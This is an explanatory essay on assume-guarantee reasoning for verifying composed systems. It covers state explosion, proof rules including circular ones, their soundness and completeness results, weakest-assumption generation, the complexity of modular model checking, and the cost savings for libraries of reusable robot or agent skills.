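# Assume-guarantee reasoning and the cost of verifying composed systems

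## Why composed systems are expensive to verify

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to prove that a system of interacting parts behaves correctly without examining the whole system at once. An engineer checks each part separately, under a stated assumption about how everything around it behaves, and then proves that the surroundings do behave that way. Computer scientists developed the method from the early 1980s onward for concurrent programs and hardware. Its possible uses now include robots and software agents that assemble their behaviour from learned skills. The method is attractive because a proof about ten parts together can take vastly more work than ten separate proofs, and the joint proof may have to start over when someone swaps a single part.

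Here, a component is any part of a system that we can describe and check separately. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including the other components. Its interface consists of all the actions, variables or messages through which the component and its environment affect each other.

### Model checking

Much of the theory developed around model checking, an automatic technique that exhaustively searches a finite model of a system to determine whether the model has a required property. If it does not, the search produces a counterexample, a specific run that violates the property.

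In *Learning to divide and conquer*, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) model each component as a labelled transition system. This is a finite set of states, including an initial state, connected by arrows that are each labelled with an action. The actions a component can take part in make up its alphabet. A component may also take internal steps, which nothing outside it can observe. A trace is the sequence of visible actions along a path from the initial state.

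The parallel composition of two components, written M1 ∥ M2, runs them together. Each of its states is a pair, with one state from each component. If an action is in both components' alphabets, they must perform it together, so it can happen only when both are ready. If an action is in only one alphabet, that component performs it while the other stays in its current state, so these actions can interleave in any order.

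A safety property requires that something bad never happens. We can write it as another small transition system, P, whose traces are the acceptable sequences of its actions. To turn P into a test, P_err, we add an error state, and wherever a state of P has no arrow for one of P's actions, we draw one to the error state. P_err runs in parallel with the system and follows its actions. The system violates P exactly when the search can reach the error state. A system that never moves satisfies every safety property. Liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, need different techniques.

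### Two kinds of growth

The search is simple, and the computation it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of states and arrows. But each state of the composition is a combination of component states, so the number of states multiplies with each added component. Ten components with ten states each give up to 10^10 combinations. This exponential growth is called state explosion. Berezin, Campos and Clarke (1998), in *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking*, name the parallel composition of interacting processes as its primary cause.

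Around 1970, before model checkers existed, Ed Ashcroft and Zohar Manna proposed verifying a concurrent program by listing every order in which its steps could occur. Jones (2023) points out in *Three Early Formal Approaches to the Verification of Concurrent Programs* that two threads of fifteen steps each can merge in more than 150 million ways. Searching over states takes far less work, because different orders often lead to the same state. Ignoring the values of variables, two such threads have only 16 × 16 = 256 joint positions. But each further thread of the same length multiplies that number by sixteen, so ten threads have about a trillion.

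Symbolic model checkers can handle much larger systems because they store sets of states as compact logical formulas instead of listing each state. Grumberg and Long (1994) report in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* that such tools can handle 10^100 states or more, but that many realistic problems are still too large. The formulas themselves can also grow too large. Berezin and colleagues call the single formula that describes every transition in the system the primary bottleneck, because its size can be exponential in the number of equations that define it.

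Reusing components creates a second kind of growth, in the number of systems to verify. With ten interchangeable parts for each of three positions, a designer can build a thousand different systems. Monolithic verification checks the fully composed system at once, so its verdict no longer applies if one part is replaced. Grumberg and Long criticized two methods of their day, which built a reduced version of the global state graph, because much of the verification had to be redone if part of the system changed.

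The two problems are separate, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. Better compression reduces the computation each check needs but not the number of checks. Assume-guarantee reasoning is interesting because it might help with both.

### The triple and the basic rule

Properties of a component often fail to carry over to the whole system, which makes it difficult to verify a system by proving something about each component alone and then combining the results. *Compositional model checking* (Clarke, Long and McMillan, 1989) centres on this difficulty. A component may also misbehave in some imaginable environment but be safe in the one it will actually have. The statement one proves about a component therefore has to mention its environment.

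The standard form for such a statement is the triple ⟨A⟩M⟨P⟩. It ties together a component M, a desired property P and an assumption A about whatever surrounds M. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Written out, for every environment E:

> if E ∥ M satisfies A, then E ∥ M satisfies P.

P is then what M guarantees under A, and A and P together form a contract. The definition covers every possible environment, but Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a single search is enough to check it for safety properties. The search explores the composition A ∥ M ∥ P_err, in which the assumption is one more transition system, and the triple is true if the error state is unreachable. The small system A represents all the environments that satisfy it.

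The basic rule for two components has two premises:

> 1. ⟨A⟩M1⟨P⟩
> 2. ⟨true⟩M2⟨A⟩
>
> Therefore ⟨true⟩M1 ∥ M2⟨P⟩.

Writing "true" in place of the assumption means that nothing is assumed. The first premise is that M1 guarantees P in any system where A holds. The second is that M2, the actual environment, satisfies A, which discharges the assumption.

The rule is sound because composition can block a component's actions but can never give it new ones. If we take any run of M1 ∥ M2 and delete the actions that M2 has no part in, we therefore get a run that M2 could perform by itself. M2 satisfies A in all its runs, so the composition satisfies A as well. P then follows from the definition of the triple, applied to M1 with M2 as the environment E.

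To use this argument, one must first find a suitable A. Letting A be M2 itself always works when the conclusion is true, but then the first premise is the same as the whole-system check. A useful assumption has to leave out most of M2's detail while ruling out enough behaviour for M1 to meet P. For years people wrote assumptions by hand, and Păsăreanu and colleagues blame that labour for the method's limited practical impact. Algorithms that find assumptions automatically came later. Circular rules, in which components rely on each other's guarantees, date from the method's earliest years.

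### A two-part channel

Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small communication channel made of two components, Input and Output. Input takes in data, sends it on, and waits for an acknowledgement. Output receives the data, outputs it, and sends the acknowledgement. The required property, Order, is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. The last row of the table is an assumption about Input's environment, treated for now as a proposal.

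| | From state 0 | From state 1 | From state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | input → 1 | send → 2 | ack → 0 |
| Output | send → 1 | output → 2 | ack → 0 |
| Order | input → 1 | output → 0 | |
| Assumption A | ack → 0, send → 1 | output → 0, send → 0 | |

Input and Output share the actions send and ack. Order mentions only input and output.

Input cannot meet Order without help. An environment is free to acknowledge data it never put out, and that permits the trace input, send, ack, input, which has two inputs with no output between them. An environment could also produce an output before any input has arrived. The assumption excludes both faults. In state 0 it has no arrow for output, so an output cannot come before a send. In state 1 it has no arrow for ack, so an acknowledgement cannot directly follow a send. (The arrow for a second send in state 1 makes no difference here, because Input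 never sends twice in a row.)

To check the first premise, we compose A, Input and Order_err and trace the possible actions. At the start only input is possible, since Input is not ready for send or ack and A forbids output. After that only send is possible. Input then waits for ack, but A does not allow it yet, so the next action must be output, which returns Order to its initial state. After ack, all three machines are in their initial states. The search has reached four joint states and found no error, so ⟨A⟩Input⟨Order⟩ is true.

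The second premise is quicker to check. Output can only repeat the cycle send, output, ack. In A, send leads from state 0 to state 1, output leads back to 0, and ack stays at 0. A allows every step, so the premise holds, and by the rule Input and Output together satisfy Order.

Splitting the check saves nothing in an example this small. Checking the whole channel visits four joint states, while checking the two premises visits four and three. The saving has to come from components with a lot of internal detail, little of which is visible at the interface. Berezin and colleagues describe a processor controller of this kind. One unit fetches instructions and another executes them, and together they have about 1,100 reachable states. The execution unit handles many different instructions, but their memory accesses fall into a few basic patterns. Replacing it with a minimised stand-in that keeps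 only the signals the fetching unit can see leaves 196 states. This technique is closely related to assume-guarantee reasoning but stricter, because the stand-in must match the real unit exactly at the interface, whereas an assumption need only permit everything the real unit does.

The channel example also shows which checks must be repeated when a part changes. Păsăreanu and colleagues replace Output with a variant, Output′, that can accept several sends before it produces an output. The first premise involves only Input, A and Order, so it still holds, and only the second must be checked again. That check fails because Output′ can perform the sequence send, send, output, and A forbids an output at that point.

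The new channel still works with Input, because Input waits for an acknowledgement after each send, so the offending sequence can never occur in the actual pair. The assumption was stricter than necessary. One repair is an assumption that stops restricting anything after two sends in a row; Output′ satisfies it, and Input still meets Order under it. Păsăreanu and colleagues' algorithm finds its own looser assumption in two further rounds and proves the property. But changing the assumption also requires rechecking the first premise. Replacing a part therefore requires one small check if the new part satisfies the old assumption, and a search for another assumption if it does not.

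### Where the method came from

The notation comes from Tony Hoare's 1969 work on sequential programs. A Hoare triple {P} S {Q} means that if program S starts in a state satisfying P and finishes, the final state satisfies Q. Susan Owicki extended this to concurrent programs in her 1975 Cornell thesis. In her method, the developer proves each thread correct as if it ran alone, then checks that no statement in one thread invalidates a step in another thread's proof. Jones observes in his history that if this final check fails, the developer has to start over.

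Assume-guarantee reasoning came from writing the expected interference into the specification from the outset. Misra and Chandy (1981) did this in *Proofs of Networks of Processes* for processes that communicate only by messages, giving each process a pair of assertions modelled on Hoare's. Jones (1981) began the treatment of programs that share memory in *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*. Jones's 1983 journal article, *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, gives each process a rely-condition, which describes the changes it must tolerate from others, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the changes it may make itself.

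One of the article's examples is a parallel search for the first array entry with some property. Several tasks share a variable that holds the lowest matching position found so far. Each task relies on the others never to raise it, and guarantees to change it only by lowering it to another matching position. Before anyone writes the tasks in detail, the developer proves that every task's guarantee implies what the others rely on. Developers can then write each task from its own specification.

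Grumberg and Long credit Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1984) with the present form of the triple, in which A and P are temporal formulas. The 1989 paper by Clarke and colleagues brought compositional checking to model checkers. Its method composes a component with small interface processes that model the component's environment and are typically much simpler than the actual environment. Properties checked on this composition are guaranteed to hold in the full system.

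### Libraries of reusable skills

A skill is a reusable component that carries out one kind of task, such as a trained control policy for grasping or a software agent's packaged procedure for filing a report. People build libraries of skills so that they can recombine them. Each new job may need different skills in a different order, and whole-system checking has to treat each such combination as a new system. The number of possible systems grows with every skill added to the library, because the new skill can combine with all those already there.

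The same reasoning applies when skills run one after another, as they often do, rather than side by side. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* that the basic rule closely resembles Hoare's rule for sequential programs. Under Hoare's rule, one proves that the first program ends in a state satisfying some intermediate condition and that the second works from any such state. For a robot that grasps a cup and then carries it, the intermediate condition might be that the cup is upright and firmly held, which the grasping skill guarantees and the carrying skill assumes.

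The triple suits a library because it covers every environment that satisfies A, including those nobody has built yet. A proof that the carrying skill works whenever the cup starts upright and firmly held still applies after the gripper or grasping policy changes. Each new combination requires only a check that the assumption holds. If a new grasping skill sometimes leaves the cup tilted, the check fails, and as with Output′, that failure alone does not show whether the combination is unsafe or the assumption was too strict. A trained policy also has no written statement of what it needs from its surroundings, so somebody has to work out the assumption before there is any proof to reuse.

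## The proof rules, including circular ones

The basic rule handles two components, one of which depends on the other. Most systems have more components, which often depend on each other, so researchers have proposed many other rules. Two standards apply to all of them. A rule is sound if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are; an unsound rule lets an engineer certify a faulty system. A rule is complete if, for every true conclusion, we can choose assumptions that make the premises true. Some correct systems can't be proved correct with an incomplete rule.

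The basic rule is sound and complete, but it is complete only because M2 itself can be used as the assumption. Completeness therefore does not guarantee that the rule reduces the work of verification.

### Properties that survive composition

Every rule requires facts about a component to stay true once the component joins a system, and some facts do not. Grumberg and Long start from a branching-time logic, which can express that something holds on all paths from a state or on some path. They keep only "on all paths" and allow negation only on basic facts about a single state, because "not on all paths" would bring "on some path" back in. They prove that any formula in this fragment that is true of a component, whatever its environment, is true of every system containing the component. Composition never gives a component new behaviour, so a statement about all its paths still holds.

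The fragment is strictly more expressive than linear temporal logic, the usual language for properties of individual runs. It excludes claims such as "it is always possible to reach a state where p holds", because composition can make them false. In the channel example, the Input component by itself can always return to the state in which it accepts new data, but it can't if its partner never acknowledges anything.

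Even the formulas that survive can hold vacuously. If two components block each other completely, the composition has no infinite paths, so any formula about all paths is true. Deadlock therefore has to be checked separately.

### Chains of components

Namjoshi and Trefler extend the basic rule to n components by linking assertions in a chain. To prove that the system guarantees g when the outside world satisfies f:

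If there are assertions h0, h1, …, hn such that f implies h0, hn implies g, and ⟨h(i−1)⟩Mi⟨hi⟩ is true for each i from 1 to n, then ⟨f⟩M1 ∥ … ∥ Mn⟨g⟩ is true.

Each triple mentions one component. M1 assumes h0 and guarantees h1, M2 assumes h1 and guarantees h2, and so on. Soundness follows by induction on the number of components: if the first i components together guarantee hi, adding the next one guarantees h(i+1). The chain is also complete, since we can let hi be f together with a full description of the first i components, so that the last assertion describes the whole system. Namjoshi and Trefler concede that this makes the rule "trivially complete" in some sense, and they regard this as typical of completeness proofs in the field.

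Components that exchange messages are hard to verify in a pipeline, but a proof can handle them by using one component twice. Grumberg and Long justify a proof in which M satisfies A, M′ satisfies A′ under the assumption A, and M satisfies the required property under the assumption A′. The proof is sound because running a second copy of M alongside the first doesn't rule out any of M's behaviors.

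Some papers call this pattern circular because the proof returns to a component it has already used. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) extends it to systems whose step probabilities depend on unknown parameters. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) gives a version whose conclusion holds for the parameter values that satisfy all the premises. Despite the name, the pattern is easier than cases in which a claim supports itself, because each step relies on an earlier one.

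### A symmetric rule

A chain also forces the engineer to decide which component comes first. Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, give a rule that treats both components alike:

> 1. ⟨A1⟩M1⟨P⟩
> 2. ⟨A2⟩M2⟨P⟩
> 3. No sequence of actions violates both A1 and A2.
>
> Therefore ⟨true⟩M1 ∥ M2⟨P⟩.

The first two premises check that each component meets P in any environment that respects its assumption. The third replaces the usual discharge step. To see why the rule is sound, suppose the composition has a run that violates P. M1 takes part in that run, so by the first premise the run violates A1. By the second premise it also violates A2, but the third premise rules out such a run.

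Barringer and colleagues arrived at the third premise through a failed version of the rule, in which P had to imply both assumptions. Their counterexample has two identical components that can repeatedly perform the actions a and b in either order, and a property P that requires a to come first each time. If both assumptions are P, each component meets P because its assumption removes the bad order, and P implies both assumptions. Yet both components can begin with b, so the pair can too, which violates P. The third premise rules out this choice of assumptions because the one-action sequence b violates both.

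The symmetric rule is also complete. The proof uses each component's weakest assumption, which allows exactly the environments in which the component satisfies P. A sequence that violates both weakest assumptions corresponds to a run that both components can perform and that violates P, so a correct system has no such sequence. Stricter assumptions may fail the third premise even when the system is correct. Barringer and colleagues therefore offer a variant that allows sequences to violate both assumptions if they satisfy P.

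### How circular reasoning fails

In a circular rule, each component's guarantee discharges the other's assumption. Suppose M1 controls a variable x and M2 controls a variable y. M1 keeps x equal to the present value of y, with no delay, and M2 keeps y equal to the present value of x. Both of these triples are true:

> ⟨y is always 0⟩M1⟨x is always 0⟩
>
> ⟨x is always 0⟩M2⟨y is always 0⟩

Both triples can hold without both variables always being 0. The variables can start at 1 and stay there, since they remain equal, and in such a run both triples still hold because their assumptions are false. Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, gives a simpler example with two components that restrict nothing. Each assumes some property and guarantees the same property, so both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

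Induction over time repairs the argument. The premises have to change so that each guarantee at step t needs the other only up to step t−1:

If y was 0 at every step before t, then M1 makes x 0 at step t. If x was 0 at every step before t, then M2 makes y 0 at step t.

At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so the premises require both variables to start at 0 unconditionally. After that, if both have been 0 up to step t−1, both are 0 at step t. The two components above fail the new premises, since M1 permits x to be 1 at step 0. Components that copy each other's previous value pass if they start at 0, but fail at step 0 if they start at 1.

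We can also see why the repair works by considering what a first violation would require. The first component to break its guarantee would have to do so after its assumption had held at every earlier step, which would contradict its premise.

Some models, such as Moore machines, have the delay built in. A Moore machine, a common model of synchronous circuits, has an output that depends only on its current state and therefore only on earlier inputs. Maier notes that the tempting circular rule is sound for these machines as long as no two of them control the same output. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) develops a general algebra on this basis, in which the guarantee about a machine's outputs holds whenever the machine is in a safe state.

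### Abadi and Lamport's theorem

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, motivate circular proofs with a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. Suppose the first process is implemented in two stages, so that it copies b into a private variable and then subtracts the copy. This is correct only if b does not change between the two stages. The second process's specification guarantees this by letting b change only when b is larger. But if the second process is also implemented in two stages, it meets that specification only if a does not change between them, so the correctness of each implementation depends on the correctness of the other.

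Their general theorem uses a stronger reading of "M is guaranteed under assumption E", written here as E ▷ M. It means that M holds at least one step longer than E. If E holds for the first n states of a run, M holds for the first n+1, and if E holds for the whole run, so does M. This is no harder to implement than the weaker reading, "if E then M". To satisfy only the weaker reading, a component would have to break M early and rely on its environment to break E later, which no component can predict.

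Suppose n components have the contracts E1 ▷ M1 to En ▷ Mn, and we want the whole to satisfy E ▷ M. If all these are safety properties, and no two components (counting the environment as one) change their output variables in the same step, the theorem comes down to this:

> 1. E, M1, …, Mn together imply each of the assumptions E1, …, En.
> 2. E, M1, …, Mn together imply M.
>
> Therefore the composition satisfies E ▷ M.

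The premises involve only contracts, so an engineer can prove once that a component meets its contract, then check only that the contracts fit together for each new combination. This is the theorem's most useful feature for a library of skills, although checking the fit must still include all the contracts at once.

An example from Abadi and Lamport shows why the condition on output variables is needed. They connect two queues in series, each able to hold N values, and show that the pair behaves as one queue for 2N+1 values, with the extra value held in the channel between them. Each queue assumes that its neighbours follow a handshake protocol. If the first queue sends a value into the middle channel just as the outside receiver acknowledges another value, the step violates the second queue's assumption, which does not allow simultaneous changes. The second queue is then released from its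 guarantee and may output anything. The larger queue's assumption does not mention the middle channel, so its guarantee still has to hold. The proof works once they add the condition that different components never change their outputs at the same time.

### Why liveness needs more

The two components start at 0 and copy each other's previous value. Suppose x and y must each eventually be 1. If y is ever 1, x is 1 one step later, so M1 guarantees that x is eventually 1 under the assumption that y is. M2 likewise guarantees that y is eventually 1 under the assumption that x is. But because both variables start at 0, they stay at 0 forever and neither requirement is met.

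The first-violation argument does not apply here, because a run can violate "x is eventually 1" without any single step violating it. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

Their full theorem allows liveness in the guarantees, but the circular argument cannot use it. A property's safety part is the strongest safety property that follows from it. Only the safety parts of E and the guarantees may be used to discharge the assumptions, so in practice the assumptions have to be safety properties. If a component needs its environment to make progress, the specifier moves that need into the guarantee, in the form "if the environment keeps going, so does this component".

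*Assume-Guarantee Based Compositional Reasoning for Synchronous Timing Diagrams* (Amla, Emerson and colleagues, 2001) allows liveness assumptions and adds a check that the circular argument is grounded. To prove a property T of M1 ∥ M2, one picks two specifications, Q1 and Q2, to stand in for the components. Together they must imply T, M1 must satisfy Q1 when composed with Q2, and M2 must satisfy Q2 when composed with Q1. Q1 must not block M2, and Q2 must not block M1. The added check requires that, for one of the components taken alone, every run in which the safety part of T holds also satisfies at least one of T, Q1 and Q2.

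This suffices because if either stand-in holds in a run of the full system, the circular premises imply the other, and the two together imply T. The copying components fail the check because each permits a run in which both variables stay at 0. The check is unnecessary when T is a safety property. Amla and colleagues prove that their rule is sound and complete.

### What the completeness results cover

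Circular rules need care to make them sound, and some well-known ones are incomplete, meaning they cannot prove every true property. Namjoshi and Trefler show this with two components that pass four tokens around a ring, held in the variables l1, r1, l2 and r2. At each step l1 takes the value of r2, r1 takes that of l1, l2 takes that of r1, and r2 takes that of l2. All four variables start true, so l1 and l2 are always true. But a circular rule derived from work by Ken McMillan, which practitioners had used on large designs, cannot prove this. The rule builds its assumptions from the properties in the goal, here l1 and l2, and the next value of l1 depends on r2, which is not in the goal.

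They also find a gap in how Abadi and Lamport's method handles liveness. One component repeatedly sets y to 1, and the other copies y into x, so both variables are 1 infinitely often. The copying component needs to assume that y is 1 infinitely often, and no safety property can replace that assumption.

Abadi and Lamport describe their theorem for decomposing a system as complete, but call this result "of no significance". One can always satisfy the theorem's premises by treating the entire system as a single component, but this saves no work. Namjoshi and Trefler, by contrast, hold the division into components fixed.

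Their own circular rule closes these gaps with helper assertions, h1 and h2, which the prover is free to invent. To show that g1 and g2 always hold:

For M1, if g2 and h2 held at every earlier step, then h1 holds now, and g1 holds now if h2 does. The same condition applies to M2, with 1 and 2 exchanged.

In the token example, choosing r1 and r2 as the helpers completes the proof. Namjoshi and Trefler prove the rule sound and complete for all of linear temporal logic, and extend it to n components. They also prove that the helpers need to mention only variables on the interface between the components, provided that any outside assumption also mentions only those variables. This limits the helpers' vocabulary, which is useful when the interface is small, but not their length.

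Maier's paper proves what looks like the opposite result, that no circular rule can be sound, complete and compositional at once. In the paper, a rule is circular if its premises alone do not ensure the conclusion, so that it needs a side condition to exclude cases where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It is compositional if neither the premises nor the side condition examines both components together, though the side condition may combine the answers to a fixed, finite set of questions about each component separately. It is complete if the side condition holds in every case where the premises and the conclusion are true.

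One of Maier's examples gives a concrete version of the proof. Let component k either tick forever or tick exactly k times and sound an alarm from then on. Two such components have to tick and sound the alarm together, so a pair can reach the alarm only if their numbers match. Each component guarantees that the alarm never sounds if it may assume the same property, so the circular premises are true for every pair, but the conclusion is true only for pairs with different numbers. There are infinitely many components and only finitely many sets of answers, so some two components, say 3 and 5, give the same answers when placed first. The side condition then cannot distinguish component 3 with component 5 from component 5 with component 5, although a correct one would have to accept the first pair and reject the second.

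This argument doesn't apply to rules with helper assertions, because the prover can choose new ones for each system. For components 3 and 5, one can assert that the second component never sounds an alarm except after exactly five ticks, and check the first component against that assertion. Maier points out that someone has to find the helpers, so the check is simpler but the search is harder. A rule without helpers avoids the search but will fail to verify some correct systems. Maier considers such rules suitable for model checkers, where state explosion is the main worry, and thinks complete, non-compositional rules are more useful in proofs by hand.

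### Whether complex rules are necessary

Namjoshi and Trefler also weaken the case for circular rules by showing how to turn any proof by their circular rule into a proof by the basic one, and the reverse. For two components and properties in linear temporal logic, circularity therefore adds nothing to what can be proved. Viswanathan and Viswanathan (2001), in *Foundations for Circular Compositional Reasoning*, hold that proofs about systems of many components require circularity. That seems too strong as a claim about logic, at least for two components, but it is easier to defend as a claim about convenience. The translation puts an entire circular premise, including its references to earlier steps and helpers, into the single intermediate assertion of the basic rule. Designers also tend to connect components by handshakes in which each side waits for the other, and a circular proof follows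 the same back-and-forth.

The answer also depends on the model. Siirtola, Tripakis and Heljanko (2015), in *When Do We (Not) Need Complex Assume-Guarantee Rules?*, compare assume-guarantee rules with a much simpler one, which checks each component against its own specification and then combines the results. In labelled transition systems, the models used for the channel example, they find that some assume-guarantee rules are unsound and that the simple rule cannot replace all the sound ones, so they supply a general sound rule.

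The outcome is different for interface automata, which separate a component's inputs from its outputs and specify which inputs it accepts in each state. An implementation must accept every input that its specification accepts, and may produce only outputs that the specification allows. Siirtola and colleagues prove that all assume-guarantee rules are sound for these models and that the simple rule can replace every one of them. The list of acceptable inputs is already an assumption about the environment, so the circular reasoning takes place inside the comparison between component and specification. An engineer who can describe the components this way does not need the complex rules, but must write down which inputs each component accepts.

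### Influences outside the interface

All these theorems are about models, and a rule covers only the influences that the interface lists. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a circuit whose input lines should carry 0 or 1. If a line has a voltage halfway between, the output may also fall outside its intended range. An assumption can exclude the halfway voltage only if the model can represent it.

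The same difficulty arises with two robot skills that draw on one battery. If neither skill's interface includes the charge level, the composition omits this dependence. Both contracts can then hold in the model and be compatible with each other while the real robot runs out of power halfway through the job. Adding the charge level to the interfaces fixes the model, but both skills then need new assumptions and new proofs.

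## What theory says about the savings

Sound assume-guarantee rules justify checking components separately. Whether this takes less computation than checking the whole system at once depends on how many separate checks are needed and how hard each one is.

### The best case

If a library has 50 skills and each task runs five of them in sequence, with repeats allowed, there are 50^5 = 312,500,000 possible sequences. Each sequence needs its own whole-system check.

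Now suppose every skill has a contract with a start condition, which it assumes, and an end condition, which it guarantees. Verifying the skills takes 50 proofs. One skill can follow another if the earlier skill's end condition implies the later one's start condition. There are at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 such pairs to check, counting each skill followed by itself. A sequence is then safe to run if the initial situation satisfies the first skill's start condition and all four consecutive pairs in the sequence passed the check.

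| | Sequences to verify as wholes | Skill proofs | Pair checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of 50 skills | 312,500,000 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Adding a 51st skill | 32,525,251 | 1 | 101 |
| Replacing a skill, same contract | 30,024,751 | 1 | 0 |

The 101 checks pair the new skill with each old skill in both orders, and once with itself. The savings grow with the length of the task. With ten steps there are almost 10^17 sequences, but the proofs and pair checks are the same as for shorter tasks.

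The first of two requirements for these savings is that the handover condition captures everything later skills depend on. Suppose a robot opens a fridge, picks up a bottle from the counter and puts it in the fridge. The last skill assumes that the fridge is open. If the middle skill's end condition covers only the bottle, the pair check fails even though the sequence works. Leaving the door out of the model altogether is worse, because the check then passes even when the door is shut.

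The middle skill's contract could instead promise to leave the door as it was. Such a contract relates the situation after the skill runs to the situation before it. Lickly, Henzinger and Lee observe that interface theories often failed to capture such relations, and that some could not describe a component that receives a number n and returns n + 1. They developed a theory that can. With relational contracts, however, a list of approved pairs is no longer enough. Whether the door is open at the third step depends on the first step, so someone has to work out which facts hold after each step of a sequence. This takes a small calculation per sequence, which is much less work than a fresh proof.

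The other requirement is that the task's property follows from the chain of contracts. "The robot never drops anything" follows if every skill guarantees it during its own run. The handovers alone don't imply that "the job takes less than ten minutes", so each contract must also bound its skill's duration, and the verifier must add up the bounds for each sequence.

### When contracts multiply

Suppose ten yes/no facts at the interface affect what a skill can promise, such as whether the floor is wet or the battery is low. If each fact matters separately, one contract can cover them in ten clauses. One clause per fact is no longer enough when the facts interact. For example, a robot might be able to carry a full cup over a wet floor, or with a low battery, but not both.

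In the worst case, each skill needs a separate variant of its contract for every combination of the ten facts. That means 2^10 = 1,024 variants per skill and 51,200 proofs for the library. Comparing every variant with every other takes about 2.6 billion pair checks, more than eight times the number of five-step sequences. Adding a 51st skill would take 1,024 proofs and about 106 million pair checks.

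The pair count overstates the checking needed. If each variant fixes all ten facts both before and after, its end condition matches exactly one variant of each possible successor. A program can look up those 2.56 million pairs directly and skip the rest. The proofs are harder to avoid, and their number doubles with each further fact. This is another state explosion, caused by the interface rather than the components' internal detail.

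The counts also don't reflect how long each check takes. A computer can compare two lists of ten facts almost instantly, but a single proof about a complicated skill may be infeasible. A billion such comparisons could therefore take less time than a thousand such proofs.

Leaving facts out of the interface reduces the count but may make the contracts wrong. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) warn that component interfaces generally contain too little information for others to build on them safely. They find that specifications in industrial supply chains often omit failure modes and interference through shared resources.

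*Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* (Filippidis, 2019) describes an algorithm that finds which facts are safe to leave out. It derives a specification for each component from the specification for the whole system, and removes variables that the component does not need to do its part. But Filippidis proves that, for a common class of specifications, suitable contracts without memory do not always exist. Suitable contracts exist once variables are added to record relevant parts of the history. The handover in a skill library may therefore have to include facts about earlier events as well as the present situation.

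### The weakest assumption

For a finite-state component, an algorithm can work out exactly what the component needs from its surroundings. For a component M and a property P, this is the weakest assumption A, familiar from the symmetric rule's completeness proof. For every environment E:

> E satisfies A if and only if E ∥ M satisfies P.

The weakest assumption would be the ideal contract for a library, because a failed check would prove that the combination is unsafe. With a stricter assumption, a failed check does not show whether the combination is safe, as happened when Output′ replaced Output in the channel example.

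Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, construct the weakest assumption in three steps:

1. Compose M with P_err, the test for violations of P, and hide M's internal actions, which the environment can neither see nor block.
2. Treat a state as an error if M can get from there to the error state by hidden actions alone, since no environment could prevent it. If this includes the initial state, M violates P in every environment.
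3. Make the result deterministic, so that each sequence of visible actions leads to one state. Each new state is the set of old states that M might be in, and the whole set counts as an error if any member does. Then add a state that permits everything, for sequences M can never take part in, and delete the error state.

In the channel example, the hidden action of the Input component is input, so before the first send the environment cannot observe whether Input has taken in its data. An output at that point might come too early, so the assumption forbids it. After a send, the assumption requires exactly one output before the acknowledgement. If the environment performs a sequence that Input never takes part in, such as two sends in a row, the assumption no longer restricts it. The assumption has four states, and Output′ satisfies it.

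The third step can require a great deal of computation, because a machine with n states has 2^n sets of states. Suppose a component's environment presses buttons a and b. The component may secretly pick any press of a, count 19 further presses, and sound an alarm if the very next press is a third button, stop. This component needs only a little over twenty states. To be sure of avoiding the alarm, the environment must never press stop when its twentieth most recent press was an a. A deterministic machine can enforce this only by storing the last twenty presses, which takes 2^20 states, or more than a million.

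The assumption that the environment never presses stop is far smaller and also prevents the alarm. It needs only one state, but it excludes many safe environments. Smaller assumptions often have this drawback. Later learning algorithms take advantage of having more than one workable assumption by stopping at any that is good enough for the proof at hand.

Giannakopoulou and colleagues tried their construction on the software that carries out plans for NASA's experimental K9 Mars rover, checking one component for two properties. For the first property, the composition of the component with the property had 426 states and the final assumption had 12. For the second, the composition had 524 states and the assumption had 7, and the design of the surrounding software satisfied that assumption. Making the machine deterministic did not cause a state explosion, because the second step had already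 removed almost all the uncertainty about M's state. They expect assumptions to be small wherever components interact through narrow interfaces.

Two checks of one design are weak evidence for that expectation. Giannakopoulou and colleagues also describe two ways growth could return. A component on its own may have far more states than it reaches inside the system, because nothing limits its behaviour. If the assumption for one component becomes the property to prove for the next, the assumptions may also grow at each stage.

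### What a single check can cost

If the assumption is a transition system, as in the channel example, the computation needed to check a triple grows roughly with the product of the sizes of A, M and P_err. But engineers often write assumptions as temporal-logic formulas, and a short formula can describe a very large transition system.

In *On the complexity of modular model checking*, Vardi studies assumptions in linear temporal logic paired with guarantees in CTL, a branching-time logic. The running time of his algorithm grows linearly with the size of the component and of the guarantee, but doubly exponentially with the length of the assumption. Leaving out constants, 2^(2^n) is 256 when n is 3 and more than four billion when n is 5. Vardi proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so every algorithm for it needs an exponential amount of memory on some inputs.

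Kupferman and Vardi extended the analysis to assumptions in branching-time logic. In *Modular model checking* (1998) they reduce the problem to ordinary model checking. One way is to compose the component with a maximal model of the assumption, a system that includes every behaviour the assumption permits. This model can be enormous.

The complexity of assume-guarantee model checking depends on the logic. In *An automata-theoretic approach to modular model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi (2000) consider two logics that can express claims only about all paths. In the simpler one, ∀CTL, each "on all paths" governs a single temporal operator such as "always" or "eventually". The problem is PSPACE-complete for this logic, which means that a polynomial amount of memory is enough, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. For the richer logic, ∀CTL*, which allows temporal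 operators to be combined freely, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. With assumptions in linear temporal logic, it remains EXPSPACE-hard even if the guarantee is one fixed formula.

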